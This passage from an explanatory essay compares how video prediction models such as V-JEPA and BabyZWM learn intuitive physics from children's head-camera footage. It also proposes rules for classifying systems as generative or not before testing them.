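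Tutorials are also filmed and edited for viewers. To find out whether a child's own view teaches more, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. They tested it on the harder IntPhys 2:

| Model | Training video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
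| VideoMAE | The same head-camera collection | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

With 506 pairs of clips, chance moves a score by about two points, so the differences between the models mean little. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and type of video may not be enough. The result is weaker evidence about child-like video specifically, because V-JEPA 2 also fails the test, so the test can't show whether 472 hours is too little.

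The model may also have had too little training. Su and colleagues cut the usual 60,000 steps to 12,000 because the dataset was small, and stopped early to avoid memorisation. From the released model's records, Xu and Cai estimate that it processed only about 260 hours of video, roughly a thousandth of what Garrido and colleagues' model processed. Xu and Cai trained their own V-JEPA for longer on BabyView, which contains 868 hours of head-camera video. After about 1,500 hours of exposure, it scored in the mid-50s on the original IntPhys and near 50% on another test. More exposure alone didn't fix the problem, though their model still processed only a tiny fraction of the video that Garrido and colleagues' model did.

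A pixel predictor has done better on the same kind of video. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network called BabyZWM on BabyView. The network receives one frame and a tenth of the patches of a slightly later frame, and predicts the pixels in the rest. Because the first frame shows what everything looks like, the network needs the patches mainly to work out what moved.

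BabyZWM scored near 100% in most categories of a test that used pictures of a hand moving objects, for example pushing one into another or pulling away a support. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well. V-JEPA 2 also came close to 100% with its usual training, but not when trained on BabyView.

LeCun's argument about pixels would predict the opposite, but the test is easy. The model sees where the hand ends up, and its prediction passes if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture. The test doesn't measure whether the model expects hidden objects to persist. Aw and colleagues also scored BabyZWM on pixels and V-JEPA 2 on representations, and they warn against comparing the scores directly. BabyZWM also makes only one guess, so its pictures blur when the future is uncertain. The result shows that a model can learn about simple pushes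 efficiently by predicting pixels, but not that a generator like Sora would learn from so little data.

A proper test would need much more footage than BabyView provides. At ten hours a day, BabyView covers about three months of waking life, or a twentieth of the 16,000 hours in LeCun's calculation. Researchers should report both the hours of unique video and the total hours processed, since the two differ by a factor of 2,000 in Garrido and colleagues' work. They should also choose events that psychologists have tested on infants, because the 96% on IntPhys 2 comes from adults and nobody knows how a one-year-old would do.

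If well-trained models of every kind failed such a test, the result would count against both camps. LeCun uses the child to argue that sight carries enough information and that generative models learn from it badly. A JEPA that failed on the same amount of video would show that changing the training target isn't enough. Supporters of scaling could repeat Adam Brown's reply that only final ability matters, but they would have to drop the claim that their models learn physics as efficiently as people do. They also couldn't be sure that a robot could learn about an unfamiliar object by handling it for a few minutes.

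Such a failure would point to something that neither design gets from watching. Su and colleagues suggest that the missing element is action, because children can relate what they see to their own movements. BabyView's cameras also recorded motion, so researchers could train the same models with and without the motion data. Another possibility is that infants start with some built-in knowledge of objects. Garrido and colleagues took V-JEPA's success as evidence that such knowledge isn't necessary, and a clear failure at child scale would weaken that conclusion.

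### Agreeing on the parts beforehand

Either side could avoid conceding a bad result by adding a component. If a generator failed the minimal pairs, its supporters could attach a program that measures the picture, or a verifier that picks the best of a hundred videos, and call the whole system generative. If a JEPA lost track of the ball, its supporters could train it to redraw the scene as well and still call it a JEPA. These might be good engineering decisions, but testing the modified systems would no longer test the original claim.

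The fairest way to classify a system is by the error that trained the part that predicts what happens next. If that error measures how well the system reproduces text, pixels or a code made for redrawing pixels, the system is generative. If it measures only the distance between learned representations, it isn't. Applied to systems already built or proposed, the rule gives:

| System | Class |
|---|---|
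| Wan2.2, or a language model that answers questions about pictures | Generative |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Not generative |
| A JEPA with a decoder that researchers add after training | Not generative, because the decoder didn't shape the predictions |
| A diffusion model that samples V-JEPA 2.1's representations | Not generative in LeCun's sense, because it doesn't have to predict pixels |
| Phantom, or Scardecchia and Yang's improved generator | Hybrid |

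The diffusion model in the fourth row is a debatable choice because it generates something, but LeCun's design also needs a way to represent several futures.

Tools need separate rules. A measuring program is acceptable if every system can use one, and researchers should report scores with and without it. A verifier must not have access to the real outcome, and every rejected attempt should count towards the computing budget. A system that uses a physics simulator written by people should be disqualified from the first two tests, because the simulator already contains the laws the model is supposed to have learned.

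If a hybrid won with equal compute, researchers would remove one part at a time to see which mattered. A large drop in scores after removing the pixel error would count against LeCun's advice to abandon generation, while a large drop after removing the representation error would count against relying on scale alone. Both sides would have to agree on the model classes, the tools and the passing scores before anyone trained a model, so that the losing side couldn't later claim the winner as one of its own.
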